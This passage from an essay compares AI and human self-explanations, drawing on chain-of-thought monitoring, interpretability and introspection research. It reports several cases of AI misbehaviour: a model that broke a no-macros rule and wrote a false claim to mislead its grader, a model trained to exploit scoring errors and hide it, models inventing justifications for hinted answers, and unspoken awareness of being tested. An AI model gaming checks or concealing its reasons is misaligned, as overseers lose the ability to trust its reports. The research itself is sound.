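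The company could have a second model read the reasoning and report errors. Yeadon and colleagues tried this with eight models and found that the models relied heavily on the final answer. Telling the models the correct answer raised the share of flawed solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong, but there was no evidence that it helped when the answer was right and the reasoning contained an error.

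The researchers then lied to seven of the models about which answers were correct. When they said a wrong answer was right, the share of flawed solutions that the models reported as flawed fell by 66 points. In 177 cases, a model had earlier identified the exact step where the reasoning went wrong, but it now accepted the solution in 98 of them. When the researchers said a correct answer was wrong, the models reported errors in sound solutions much more often. In 83% of these new reports, they blamed a particular step in the middle of the reasoning. They found faults to fit the verdict they were given, much as the participants in the card trick found attractive features in a face they had rejected.

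### Reasoning without words

Researchers have also built models that do not write their reasoning down. At each step, such a model feeds its activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. A few of these steps can replace a long text, which reduces the computation needed but leaves no written reasoning for people to read.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared versions of a model with about a billion parameters that reasoned in words, in activations or not at all. They trained every version to rely on hints, so that there would be something to detect, and then tested whether monitors could detect when a hint had changed the answer. Some monitors read text, and another was a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in activations. The probe did best in most settings and worked even when the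 model had reasoned without words.

Readable reasoning was most useful in mathematics, where it often contradicted the hinted answer. One problem is to find how many days a man who writes 20 pages a day will need to write three 400-page books. A model might calculate 50 days and then answer 60, the number in the hint. Such contradictions appeared in 79% of the cases in which the hint had changed the answer and in only 4% of the others. In everyday common-sense questions, a comparable mismatch appeared in 26% and 7% of these cases, respectively, because the model could usually write something plausible in support of the hinted option.

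Hiring resembles the common-sense questions. A model can plausibly justify a rejection by citing the two missing years, or an interview by citing the six years in warehouses, and in both cases the explanation will be consistent with the decision.

The probe's success is only partly reassuring. Ferreira and colleagues had to train it on examples in which they already knew whether the hint had made the difference. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.74 on a new set of everyday questions for one of the models that reasoned without words and 0.53 for the other. Even a perfect probe would show only whether one suspected factor mattered. It would not give the applicant any reasons, so a company using a model that reasons without words would have to fall back on self-explanations.

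### Harmless omissions and concealed causes

Apart from chance changes, the hint test counts only cases in which the hint decided the answer. Leaving out the hint is therefore different from leaving out the commute or a typing error that made no difference. It can still be harmless if the remaining reasons support the answer and the listener can check them. A student who is told the answer to a maths problem and then finds a proof may hand in the proof without mentioning the tip, and the proof is equally valid. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the model had also solved the puzzles properly, most of those omissions would not matter much.

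The same silence does harm when the listener is relying on the model for an independent judgment. Suppose a manager remarks that an applicant seems weak and asks the model for a second opinion. If the model rejects the applicant because of the remark but writes only about the missing years, the manager will wrongly think the model reached the same view independently. The professor's opinion in Young's test is a similar influence, and by the stricter count models failed to acknowledge it almost half the time. Silence about the influence of an applicant's name is worse, because the applicant may have a legal complaint and cannot check whether the name had any effect. Karvonen and Marks found this kind of silence about race and gender.

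Models can also invent reasons as well as omit them. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models then mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time, according to Young, and often constructed false justifications, as Exame reports. Inventing a justification is closer than omitting a reason to what the biased evaluators in the hiring studies did. A reader who follows an invented argument is worse off than one who gets no reasons, because the argument draws attention away from the real cause.

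Models mention what influenced them more often than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did, but a hint about a professor is a sentence in the prompt, which is much easier to notice than the position of a pair of stockings. In a fairer comparison, researchers would tell recruiters what a colleague thought of an applicant, then check whether the recruiters' notes mentioned the colleague's opinion. None of these studies did this. The black squares in Zaman and Srivastava's prompts are closer to the position of the stockings, since no sentence draws attention to them. When the squares changed the answer, the small models almost never mentioned them either.

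## Evidence from inside the network

The tests so far compare what a model writes with how it behaves. Researchers can also compare its explanation with its internal computation, which nobody can do with a recruiter. Karvonen and Marks looked inside hiring models and found that race and gender influenced the decisions. An applicant would also want to know what counted against the application, so it matters whether inspection can recover the reasons for a decision as well as the mechanisms behind it.

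### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

The network computed the sum along two parallel paths. One estimated the sum as something near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, from the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5, without any step that corresponds to carrying a 1.

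Lindsey and colleagues also checked that the memorised fact affects the model's output. The same component is active when the model completes certain journal citations, because the model has to add a volume number ending in 6 to a year ending in 9. When they replaced the component with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the year the model predicted in one citation changed from 1995 to 1998.

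The model's explanation is partly right, because the model did handle the last digits separately, but the rest describes how schools teach addition. Lindsey and colleagues think this happens because a model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add in whatever way gives correct answers. Nisbett and Wilson similarly proposed that people explain a choice by citing what would plausibly lead to it. A test of simulatability would not have exposed the model's error, because an observer who believed its explanation would still predict its answers correctly.

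Researchers can rarely check a person's explanation like this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes one exception, a patient whose surgeons had separated the two halves of the brain. Experimenters showed a chicken claw to the half that controls speech and a snow scene to the other half. The patient's left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel, and the patient explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The experimenters knew this explanation was wrong because they had controlled what each half saw.

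### Replacing Texas with California

A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret on its own. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model, which imitates part of the original with 30 million components called features. Each feature is active on relatively few texts, and researchers label it by reading those texts. For a given prompt, they can calculate which features influenced which others and draw the strongest links as a graph.

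One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", which it might have memorised. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut that skipped the Texas step also contributed.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, it named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something else.

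An intervention like this shows that the altered state affects the answer, and does so as one would expect if the state stood for Texas. It is a test because the result could have been different. It also yields something very close to an explanation by reasons, namely that the model said "Austin" because it took Dallas to be in Texas and Austin to be the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues got this explanation by studying the mechanism, without asking the model.

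The replacement model limits what the experiment can show. It reproduces the original imperfectly, and researchers cannot interpret the difference. It also takes as given how the original moves information from one word to another, so the graph cannot explain that part of the computation. The method holds the earlier layers at their altered values, which guarantees that some effects on other features will agree with the graph, so this agreement is not evidence for the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output.

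The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. We therefore can't use the addition example to estimate how often a model's account of itself is false. It is also unclear how well the method would work on a decision like the warehouse rejection. Their closest example is medical, and they chose a patient with textbook symptoms and an obvious diagnosis.

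### From an activation to English and back

Drawing and checking such graphs takes a lot of work for every prompt. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to get readable descriptions directly. They train a natural language autoencoder as follows:

1. Take an activation *h* at one word of a text, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
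2. Insert it into a copy of the model, the verbalizer, in place of one word of a fixed prompt that requests a description. The verbalizer writes four or five short pieces of English.
3. Give only this English text to a second copy, the reconstructor, which has just the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It produces *ĥ*, an estimate of the original activation.
4. Measure the distance between *h* and *ĥ*. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a close reconstruction.

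The idea is that a text that can be used to rebuild an activation must contain much of the activation's information. Nobody knows the right description of an activation, but this method doesn't require anyone to supply it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

*FVE* = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation, ‖ ‖² is the squared distance, and E is the average over many activations. If always guessing *h̄* gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15, then *FVE* = 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than always guessing *h̄* scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8.

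This reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this by first training both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be attending to at that point. They then penalise the verbalizer for straying too far from the writing style it learned from those summaries. The finished descriptions are fluent partly because the verbalizer learned from Claude's fluent guesses.

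### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same thing in Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it responded with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

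They then edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited text into two activations, *ĥ*₁ and *ĥ*₂. With Δ = *ĥ*₂ − *ĥ*₁, they changed the model's own activation at the line break to

*h*′ = *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where *α* sets the strength of the change. When it was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". In a more precise test, they replaced the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text, and this did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

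The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may just have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the developer's instructions stated that even numbers would be rewarded. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's descriptions and altered the activation to match. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit included no instruction to do so.

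This is fairly good evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced the choice. But the behaviour is fragile. Small changes to the prompt affected how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment apparently cannot be repeated with the publicly available version of the model.

### Influences nobody had guessed

The descriptions can also point to influences that nobody had thought to test by changing the input. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to that language long before the reply began and before the message contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data included translated questions with untranslated answers, and found such examples when they looked.

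In another case, the instructions for a programming task prohibited macros, which are a kind of shortcut. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it hadn't. According to the descriptions, it was considering how a grader would judge the work and meant the line to mislead the grader. None of this appeared in what it wrote. If the descriptions are right, they revealed a motive the model had not disclosed, as a check on self-explanations should.

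Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the program scoring its answers and to hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator discovered this hidden aim with the help of the descriptions, without access to the model's training data. Breaking activations down into features, another way of inspecting a model, did not reliably help.

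However, many of the verbalizer's claims are false. In one description of a text about Korean history, it claimed that the text referred to a source that the text did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 study from the MATS training programme for safety researchers, gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6. About 64% of the claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about people and other named things and 24% of those about details.

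Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring words. They treat what they find as a hypothesis and check it by another method, such as an intervention or a search of the training data. They also warn that because the verbalizer is a full language model, its descriptions may include inferences that go beyond what the activation contains, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which claim. Each description also takes about 500 tokens, so describing every word of a long text is impractical.

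### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a close reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. They imagine a description with two parts: that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstruction. If so, replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would not change the score. Even if the second part does affect the reconstruction, it improves the score by bringing *ĥ* closer to *h*, whether or not it is true.

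The MATS study offers experimental support. It trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after preparing one with ordinary summaries by Claude and the other with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the two scored almost the same, 0.70 and 0.68. But only 7.6% of the first one's claims were plausible, down from 21% before training, and only 0.7% of the second one's were.

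The claims in this experiment were about the text the model was reading, so in Šekrst and Geld's terms they belong to the part that identifies the activation, which one might have expected to be true. One likely explanation is that both autoencoders usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that this word accounts for much of the score. The study used a small model and little training data, and its best autoencoder was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. Still, a company that bought an autoencoder because of its high *FVE* would know very little about whether to believe it.

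Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not rely on the score as proof. The two groups disagree about whether the other checks are available when they matter most. Researchers can check a claim about a rhyme by changing the rhyme. A claim about a hidden aim is harder to check, since researchers could confirm the hidden aim in the trained model only because they knew somebody had planted it.

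The hardest case so far is whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 words from each of Opus 4.6's responses in 16 kinds of test, and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The share of aware responses was above 5% in ten of the 16 kinds, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The share was 4% in real coding sessions, and it tended to fall when the researchers rewrote the test questions to look more natural.

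Šekrst and Geld reply that these results show only that some state differs between tests and real use, and that this state might represent the artificial style of the questions rather than a belief about being tested. Their doubt is reasonable, but they pass over one result too quickly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found a direction in the activations by comparing a prompt stating that the model was being tested with a similar prompt that did not. Pushing the activations along this direction increased the number of descriptions that mentioned tests. Artificial style does not explain this result well, although the direction might represent the topic of testing without any belief that a test is under way.

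Šekrst and Geld suggest a test that would make the method more useful. Researchers would edit only the part of a description about what the state does, then pass the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. If the result doesn't change, the score gives that part no support. If it does change, researchers can use the difference to alter the model's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies. For example, a description of the hiring model might read "an applicant with one year as team leader, whose experience the model is discounting". Anyone can check the applicant's experience against the résumé, but checking whether the model is discounting it would require the intervention.

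### States a model can put into words

Some self-explanations are accurate and others are not, so it would help to know which internal states a model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures an activation's effect on what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains. An activation that tends to make the model mention France later would count as a representation of France, even in a text where the word never appears.

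Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these representations the J-space. They found that a model can report what is in it, bring a concept into it on request and use it for unwritten intermediate steps of reasoning. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to get the country's capital, currency or continent. When they blocked the J-space, the model still held normal conversations but lost its more demanding abilities. Most of what a model does, including producing correct grammar and recalling simple facts, takes place outside the J-space.

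The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its processing widely available for report and reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory, place the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. They wrote the commentary at Anthropic's invitation, after several exchanges with one of the researchers while the study was still changing, so it is useful expert criticism but not an independent replication.

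The J-space could help separate false explanations that resemble lies from those that resemble confabulation. If the influence of an applicant's name never enters a model's J-space, the model probably can't report it, and its denial would resemble those of the shoppers who said position had not affected them. If the influence does enter the J-space and the explanation still leaves it out, inability would not explain the omission well. To find out which happens, researchers would have to apply the lens to actual hiring decisions. Even then, a model that is ready to mention something in many contexts might not mention it when a rejected applicant asks.

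### Noticing an inserted concept

A more direct way to test self-reports is to change a model's internal state and see whether the report changes too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) took patterns of activation that represent known concepts, such as "dog" or "betrayal", added one to a model's activations, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The conversation contains no trace of the insertion, so the model cannot find the answer by reading the text.

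Models sometimes noticed the concept and named it correctly. Even Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, succeeded only about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context. He also found that some models could distinguish their own words from words he had inserted into their answers, apparently by recalling what they had intended to write. This tests self-knowledge better than Wu's swapped choices did, because the record attributes the inserted words to the model, so the model can't detect the insertion by reading the record.

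*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate success rates and no false alarms. Suppose, for example, that a model detects 20% of inserted concepts and never reports an insertion that did not happen. If researchers insert a concept in 50 of 100 trials, the model will correctly report ten insertions. It will deny an insertion in the other 90 trials, and 40 of those denials will be wrong. Its positive reports would therefore be trustworthy, but its denials would be right only 50 times out of 90, which is little better than guessing.

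Macar and colleagues found that the ability was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant its developers had trained it to be. This suggests that the ability comes mainly from the later stages of training, so developers may be able to strengthen it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. The models often detected that a concept had been inserted but could not identify it, and then guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple". A recruiter may make the same kind of mistake by feeling that something is wrong with an application and blaming the obvious lack of experience.

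These experiments show that some self-reports depend on internal states, which behavioural tests could only suggest. But an inserted concept is artificial and may play no part in a decision. A model that detects "betrayal" in its activations might still fail to detect that a name led it to rate an applicant's experience lower.

### Beliefs and desires in a network

Most of these methods find concepts, but an explanation by reasons must also include what the decider believed and wanted. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers look for such attitudes inside AI systems. Ideally, they would have a log of a system's beliefs, desires and probability estimates as they change over time. For the warehouse job, the log might show that the model believes the applicant has led a team for one year and that it wants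 someone who has led one for three. The applicant would then have an explanation by reasons that did not depend on the model's own account.

The verbalizer's descriptions look like entries in a log of this kind, but it is hard to show that a state is a belief. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, one could say that the model believed even numbers would be rewarded and wanted the reward. When the researchers reversed the belief, the model's choice changed, as a person's would if they wanted the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state might instead be a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to produce a certain output.

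To narrow this down, researchers could check whether the same edit also changes the model's answer when they ask which numbers earn a reward, or its choices in another game with the same rule. A mere tendency to write even numbers would not affect either. The varied uses of "France" in the J-space are evidence of this kind for a concept, but there is much less evidence for a desire such as wanting a reward.

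Cappelen and Dever were tempted to conclude that a network's internal workings are irrelevant to its reasons. Their book opens with Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage after a neural network gives her a credit score of 550. She asks what other meaningful considerations led to that score. The bank shows her the calculations and insists that no single point in the network means anything.

The Dallas experiment shows that a bank could be wrong to say this. Lindsey and colleagues found an internal state that represented Texas, and when they replaced it, the model's answer changed as expected. In the addition example, the model's answer and explanation both fitted the schoolbook method, and only inspecting the network revealed that it had used a different one. Knowing what happens inside a network is therefore relevant to understanding its reasons, at least in simple cases.

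Cappelen and Dever are right that the numbers alone would not have been enough. Lindsey and colleagues could label a feature "Texas" only because they had read the texts that activated it, and they confirmed the label by changing the feature and checking what the model then wrote. To answer Lucie, the bank would likewise need to find the states that stand for her income or her late payments and show that changing them changes her score.

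## Whether machines should explain more than people even if they explain equally well

Suppose the recruiter and the language model explain themselves equally well. Each gives the real reason for nine rejections out of ten, and cites "too little relevant experience" for the tenth when something else decided it. According to the double standard argument, the company should not then demand more of the model than of the recruiter. This conclusion depends on the argument's second premise, that equal transparency justifies equal demands. That premise could be false even if every comparison showed people and models to be equally transparent.

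### What the missing explanation hides

Hill grants that machines are as transparent as people but objects that they are opaque in a different way. A recruiter's unreported motives come from a brain that evolved slowly, in similar environments, and works much the same way in everyone. People have lived with such brains for a long time and know roughly what to expect of them. Developers build AI systems quickly, from very different data and for different goals, so what we learn about the hidden part of one system may not hold for the next. Hill cares how far a decider's hidden processes are "stable, uniform, and safe", and he thinks people's are more so than AI's.

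Hill's most dramatic example comes from Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A system instructed to make paper clips might turn the universe into paper clips as the best way to follow its instructions. No person would choose this, however little she knew about her own motives. Zerilli and colleagues had quoted Muehlhauser's admission that we know little about how the brain works, apart from facts such as that people duck when someone swings a bat at their eyes. Hill replies that ducking is a hidden process nobody needs to fear. He adds that a dangerous system would be worse if it could give sensible reasons, because they would disguise the danger.

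Hill applies the same argument to discrimination. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues answer the worry about biased algorithms by pointing out that people are biased too, and that compulsory software updates could do for machines what continuing education does for professionals. Hill thinks this is a strong reply if machines only repeat people's prejudices, but he is more concerned that they will develop new prejudices and new ways of hiding them. The audit by Gao, Jiang and Yan gives this some support, since it found that the direction of hiring bias reversed between generations of models.

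A small calculation shows how equally good explanations can carry unequal risks. Let *g* be the share of decisions with a false explanation, and *k* the share of the hidden causes that the company's other checks would catch. The share of decisions with a hidden cause that nobody finds is then

*g*(1 − *k*)

In an invented example, *g* is 10% for both deciders. If the company knows from experience what tends to sway recruiters, its checks might catch 90% of the hidden causes, leaving 1% of decisions with a hidden cause that the checks miss. If nobody has thought of half of what sways the model, *k* is 50% and the share is 5%. Hill's argument requires only that the share be larger for the model than for the recruiters.

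Hill denies that this is a double standard. If there were only one kind of AI, and it had changed as slowly as people and proved as predictable, he would see no relevant difference between it and people. If new kinds of people developed as fast as AI does and might care as little about everyone else, he would not let them make our decisions either.

### Dangerous people and repeatable tests

People's hidden motives can be dangerous, and people have started wars and organised massacres while giving respectable reasons. Uniformity has drawbacks as well as benefits. When most recruiters share a prejudice, an applicant meets it at one company after another, as the field experiment on names and callbacks suggests. Hill could answer that these dangers are familiar, and that institutions have had centuries to develop protections against them, such as appeals, elections and rules that require a second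 signature. His argument is more convincing as a claim about unfamiliar dangers than as a claim that people are harmless.

Models also have an advantage that Hill does not weigh, which is that a company can test them on identical cases as often as it likes. It usually has to judge a recruiter by her ordinary record. Suppose she invites 50% of applicants with one kind of name and 45% of those with another, after seeing 100 of each. The typical gap that chance alone would produce is about

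√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points is no evidence of bias. With 10,000 résumés of each kind, the typical chance gap shrinks to 0.7 points, and a difference of 5 points would be unmistakable. The model's résumés can also be the same in every other respect, whereas the recruiter's two groups of applicants may really have differed in experience.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) provides evidence that a model's past choices can reveal more than its explanations do. Like Morris and colleagues, Freedman and Toni used choices between pairs of profiles to estimate which attributes mattered. The estimates predicted a language model's further choices well, but the attribute the model named as most important only imperfectly matched the one that best explained its choice. So a company could learn a good deal about a model's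 priorities without relying on its explanations. These findings count against Hill's charge of instability, at least for a single version of a model and for attributes that researchers have thought to include.

Testing has limits that matter more for some of Hill's worries than for others. The results may not carry over to the next version of a model, and a test reveals only the effects of what somebody chose to vary. Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model goes badly wrong in one situation out of 100,000, then 10,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of never encountering the problem. Missing such rare failures hardly matters for a hiring model with a modest bias, but it makes a good test record much less reassuring for a system whose first serious failure could be a disaster.

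Hill has therefore shown that people and machines that explain their decisions equally well don't always warrant equal scrutiny, but the extra scrutiny doesn't have to be an explanation. For the warehouse company, comparing 10,000 résumés may protect applicants better than writing a longer rejection letter.

Demanding more from machines can also do harm. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a research team's warning that higher standards for opaque but more accurate algorithms may be bad for social welfare. If a bank's staff wrongly refuse 12 applicants in 100 and its model only 8, a rule against using the model leads to 400 more wrong refusals for every 10,000 applicants. The magazine rightly points out that the argument depends heavily on the words "yet more accurate". Someone has to show that algorithms are more accurate in hiring, healthcare or punishment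 before the argument applies there.

### Reasons that become true afterwards

The philosopher Uwe Peters raised a different objection in 2022, about what people do after they give a reason. When the recruiter tells her colleagues that she rejected the applicant for lack of experience, she commits to treating experience as important. They will expect her to judge the next applicant the same way, and will criticise her if she hires someone even less experienced without saying why. People learn from childhood to avoid such criticism by matching their actions to their words. Peters thinks those comparing people with machines have overlooked this effect, called mindshaping, which can make even a false explanation a guide to later decisions.

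Peters contrasts people with the tools that researchers attach to opaque algorithms. One of these, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records how the algorithm's output changes, and fits a simple model that lists the most important factors. It has no influence on the algorithm it describes. For example, an algorithm might predict from ethnicity whether prisoners will reoffend, while the tool lists age as the reason because the two are correlated in the records. That explanation will remain false until a programmer notices the error. A parole official who gave the same false reason might start to decide by age, which would make the reason true. Peters adds that letting the tool control the algorithm would defeat the purpose of using a complicated algorithm, which is to be more accurate than the simple rules such a tool can state.

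Peters warns that when a machine gives reasons in the same form as people do, people may trust it even though nothing in the machine supports that trust. They trust a stated reason partly because they assume the speaker will try to live up to it. Peters does not claim that people are always more transparent than machines, and he acknowledges that no study he knew of had compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

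Some evidence supports the argument's claim about people, including experiments in which people held on to altered political opinions after defending them. Peters's own reason for thinking that the effect is widespread is weaker. He observes that people rarely accuse one another of acting against their stated reasons, and infers that they usually act in line with them. But a rejected applicant hardly ever sees how the recruiter treated the others. Norton, Vandello and Darley studied biased evaluators whose reasons sounded fine one at a time, so a lack of complaints would not have shown whether they applied those reasons consistently.

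Even where mindshaping works, it comes too late for some people. If the recruiter rejected an applicant because of his name, he gains nothing when she judges the next ten applicants fairly on experience, unless he is deciding whether to spend two years leading a team and apply again.

### Whether language models keep to what they have said

In a language model, unlike in Peters's example, the same network makes the decision and explains it. The explanation also becomes part of the input for the rest of the conversation, so it can affect what the model does next. Whether the model treats it as a commitment is an empirical question.

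Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested something close to this by asking Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. A second message then offered advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and let Gemma answer again. In some conditions Gemma could see its original answer, and in others the letters "xx" replaced it. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the original was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted its original answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%.

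Simple copying does not explain this effect. In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one. It rejected the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, so it was evidently still using the question. In another version, the researchers told the model that the displayed answer came from a different model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. The model departed from the displayed answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. The model apparently gave an answer special weight only when the conversation presented that answer as the model's own, which Kumaran and colleagues attribute to a drive for self-consistency.

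This looks like a rudimentary form of the commitment that Peters finds in people, but Gemma was answering a question about a city's latitude, not giving a reason for a decision. A recruiter who commits to a reason applies it to other applicants, whereas Gemma only repeated its answer to the same question. The researchers also found that, once they corrected for the boost from seeing its own answer, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence about twice as far as probability theory would justify. A recruiter who gave up her commitment whenever a colleague objected would not be very predictable.

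*Alignment Revisited* (2025) comes closer to reasons. It proposes a way to measure the gap between the principle a model says it follows and the one that governs its choices in detailed scenarios. The study had to leave out one of its three models, Claude, because Claude's answers about its principles were too neutral to contain anything consistent it could be held to. But the study measures only whether the two principles agree, and mindshaping would require that stating the principle brings later choices into line with it.

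The lack of lasting memory is a more basic obstacle. Writing an explanation does not change a model's parameters, so if the company opens a fresh conversation for each applicant, the reason the model gave for the last rejection has no effect on the next decision. Peters's objection then applies in full. The company could put earlier decisions and reasons into the prompt, as courts keep a record of precedents. To check whether this works, it could take many pairs of applicants and run the second applicant's résumé with and without the first explanation in the prompt. If the model gave experience more weight after citing it in an earlier explanation, its explanations would have some of the effect that Peters describes. But the company would have to maintain the record, and the earlier explanations would constrain the model only while they remained in the prompt.

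### What a decider owes the applicant

The applicant may also have a claim to a certain kind of attention. David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argued in *Philosophical Studies* in 2023 that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. The duties concern both what decision-makers should know and how they should act on it. The recruiter would have to find out what is relevant to the application, have good grounds for thinking it relevant, and take it into account.

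Suppose a hiring manager throws away every tenth résumé unread. An applicant whose résumé was thrown away can complain that nobody read it, even if a careful reader would have rejected it too. The complaint is not about a missing explanation, since a truthful letter saying "we did not read it" would only make it stronger.

Duties of this kind suggest an answer to the double standard problem. The company has the same duty whether a person or a program sorts the applications, but it can meet that duty with less information when a person decides. A recruiter who reads the résumé and thinks about it has considered the applicant, although she cannot say how her brain weighed the two missing years. If the company leaves the reading to a model, perhaps nobody there has thought about the applicant at all. The company then needs other grounds for believing that the rejection depended on things that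 matter, and these are hard to get when the model is opaque. People can fail in this duty too. The magistrates who "passed the buck" to the police and the prosecution may not have given defendants the attention they were due.

This explains better than Hill's argument why opacity might wrong someone without harming them. But the remedy may not have to be an explanation. If tests showed that the model's rejections depended on relevant experience and not on names, the company would have much of the assurance it needs. Careful attention also doesn't guarantee a true explanation, because a recruiter can think about an application for an hour and still be influenced by the name.

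### An argument for the decision instead of an account of it

In 2026 the philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu proposed replacing the demand for transparency with a demand for what they call justifiability. An algorithm is transparent if people can see how it reached a decision. Justifiability requires instead that the system help people understand why the decision is correct. They imagine an opaque model that makes recommendations and a second model that argues for them. The argument need not describe how the opaque model arrived at its recommendation.

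In their main example, Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but would probably cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite. Food is so important in his culture that he would see little point in living without enjoying it. His doctor is inclined to recommend chemotherapy, while the AI recommends palliative care, partly because Dave's ethnic group is correlated with preferences like his. If the doctor learned only that ethnicity had played a part, she might dismiss good advice as prejudice. An argument that mentioned how chemotherapy would affect Dave's enjoyment of food would draw her attention to the fact she had overlooked.

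Another of Muralidharan and Savulescu's cases seems to count against their view. A bank refuses a loan to Sam, who is black and has a credit score of 680, on the grounds that his score is below 720. Similar white applicants are refused only below about 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each refusal looks justified by itself. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that the bank should regularly check its justifications for consistency. In their view, knowing that the algorithm used race would not settle whether the procedure was fair, because race can be a proxy for things that affect repayment. They add that we already judge human officials by whether their stated reasons are acceptable and consistently applied, without trying to read their minds.

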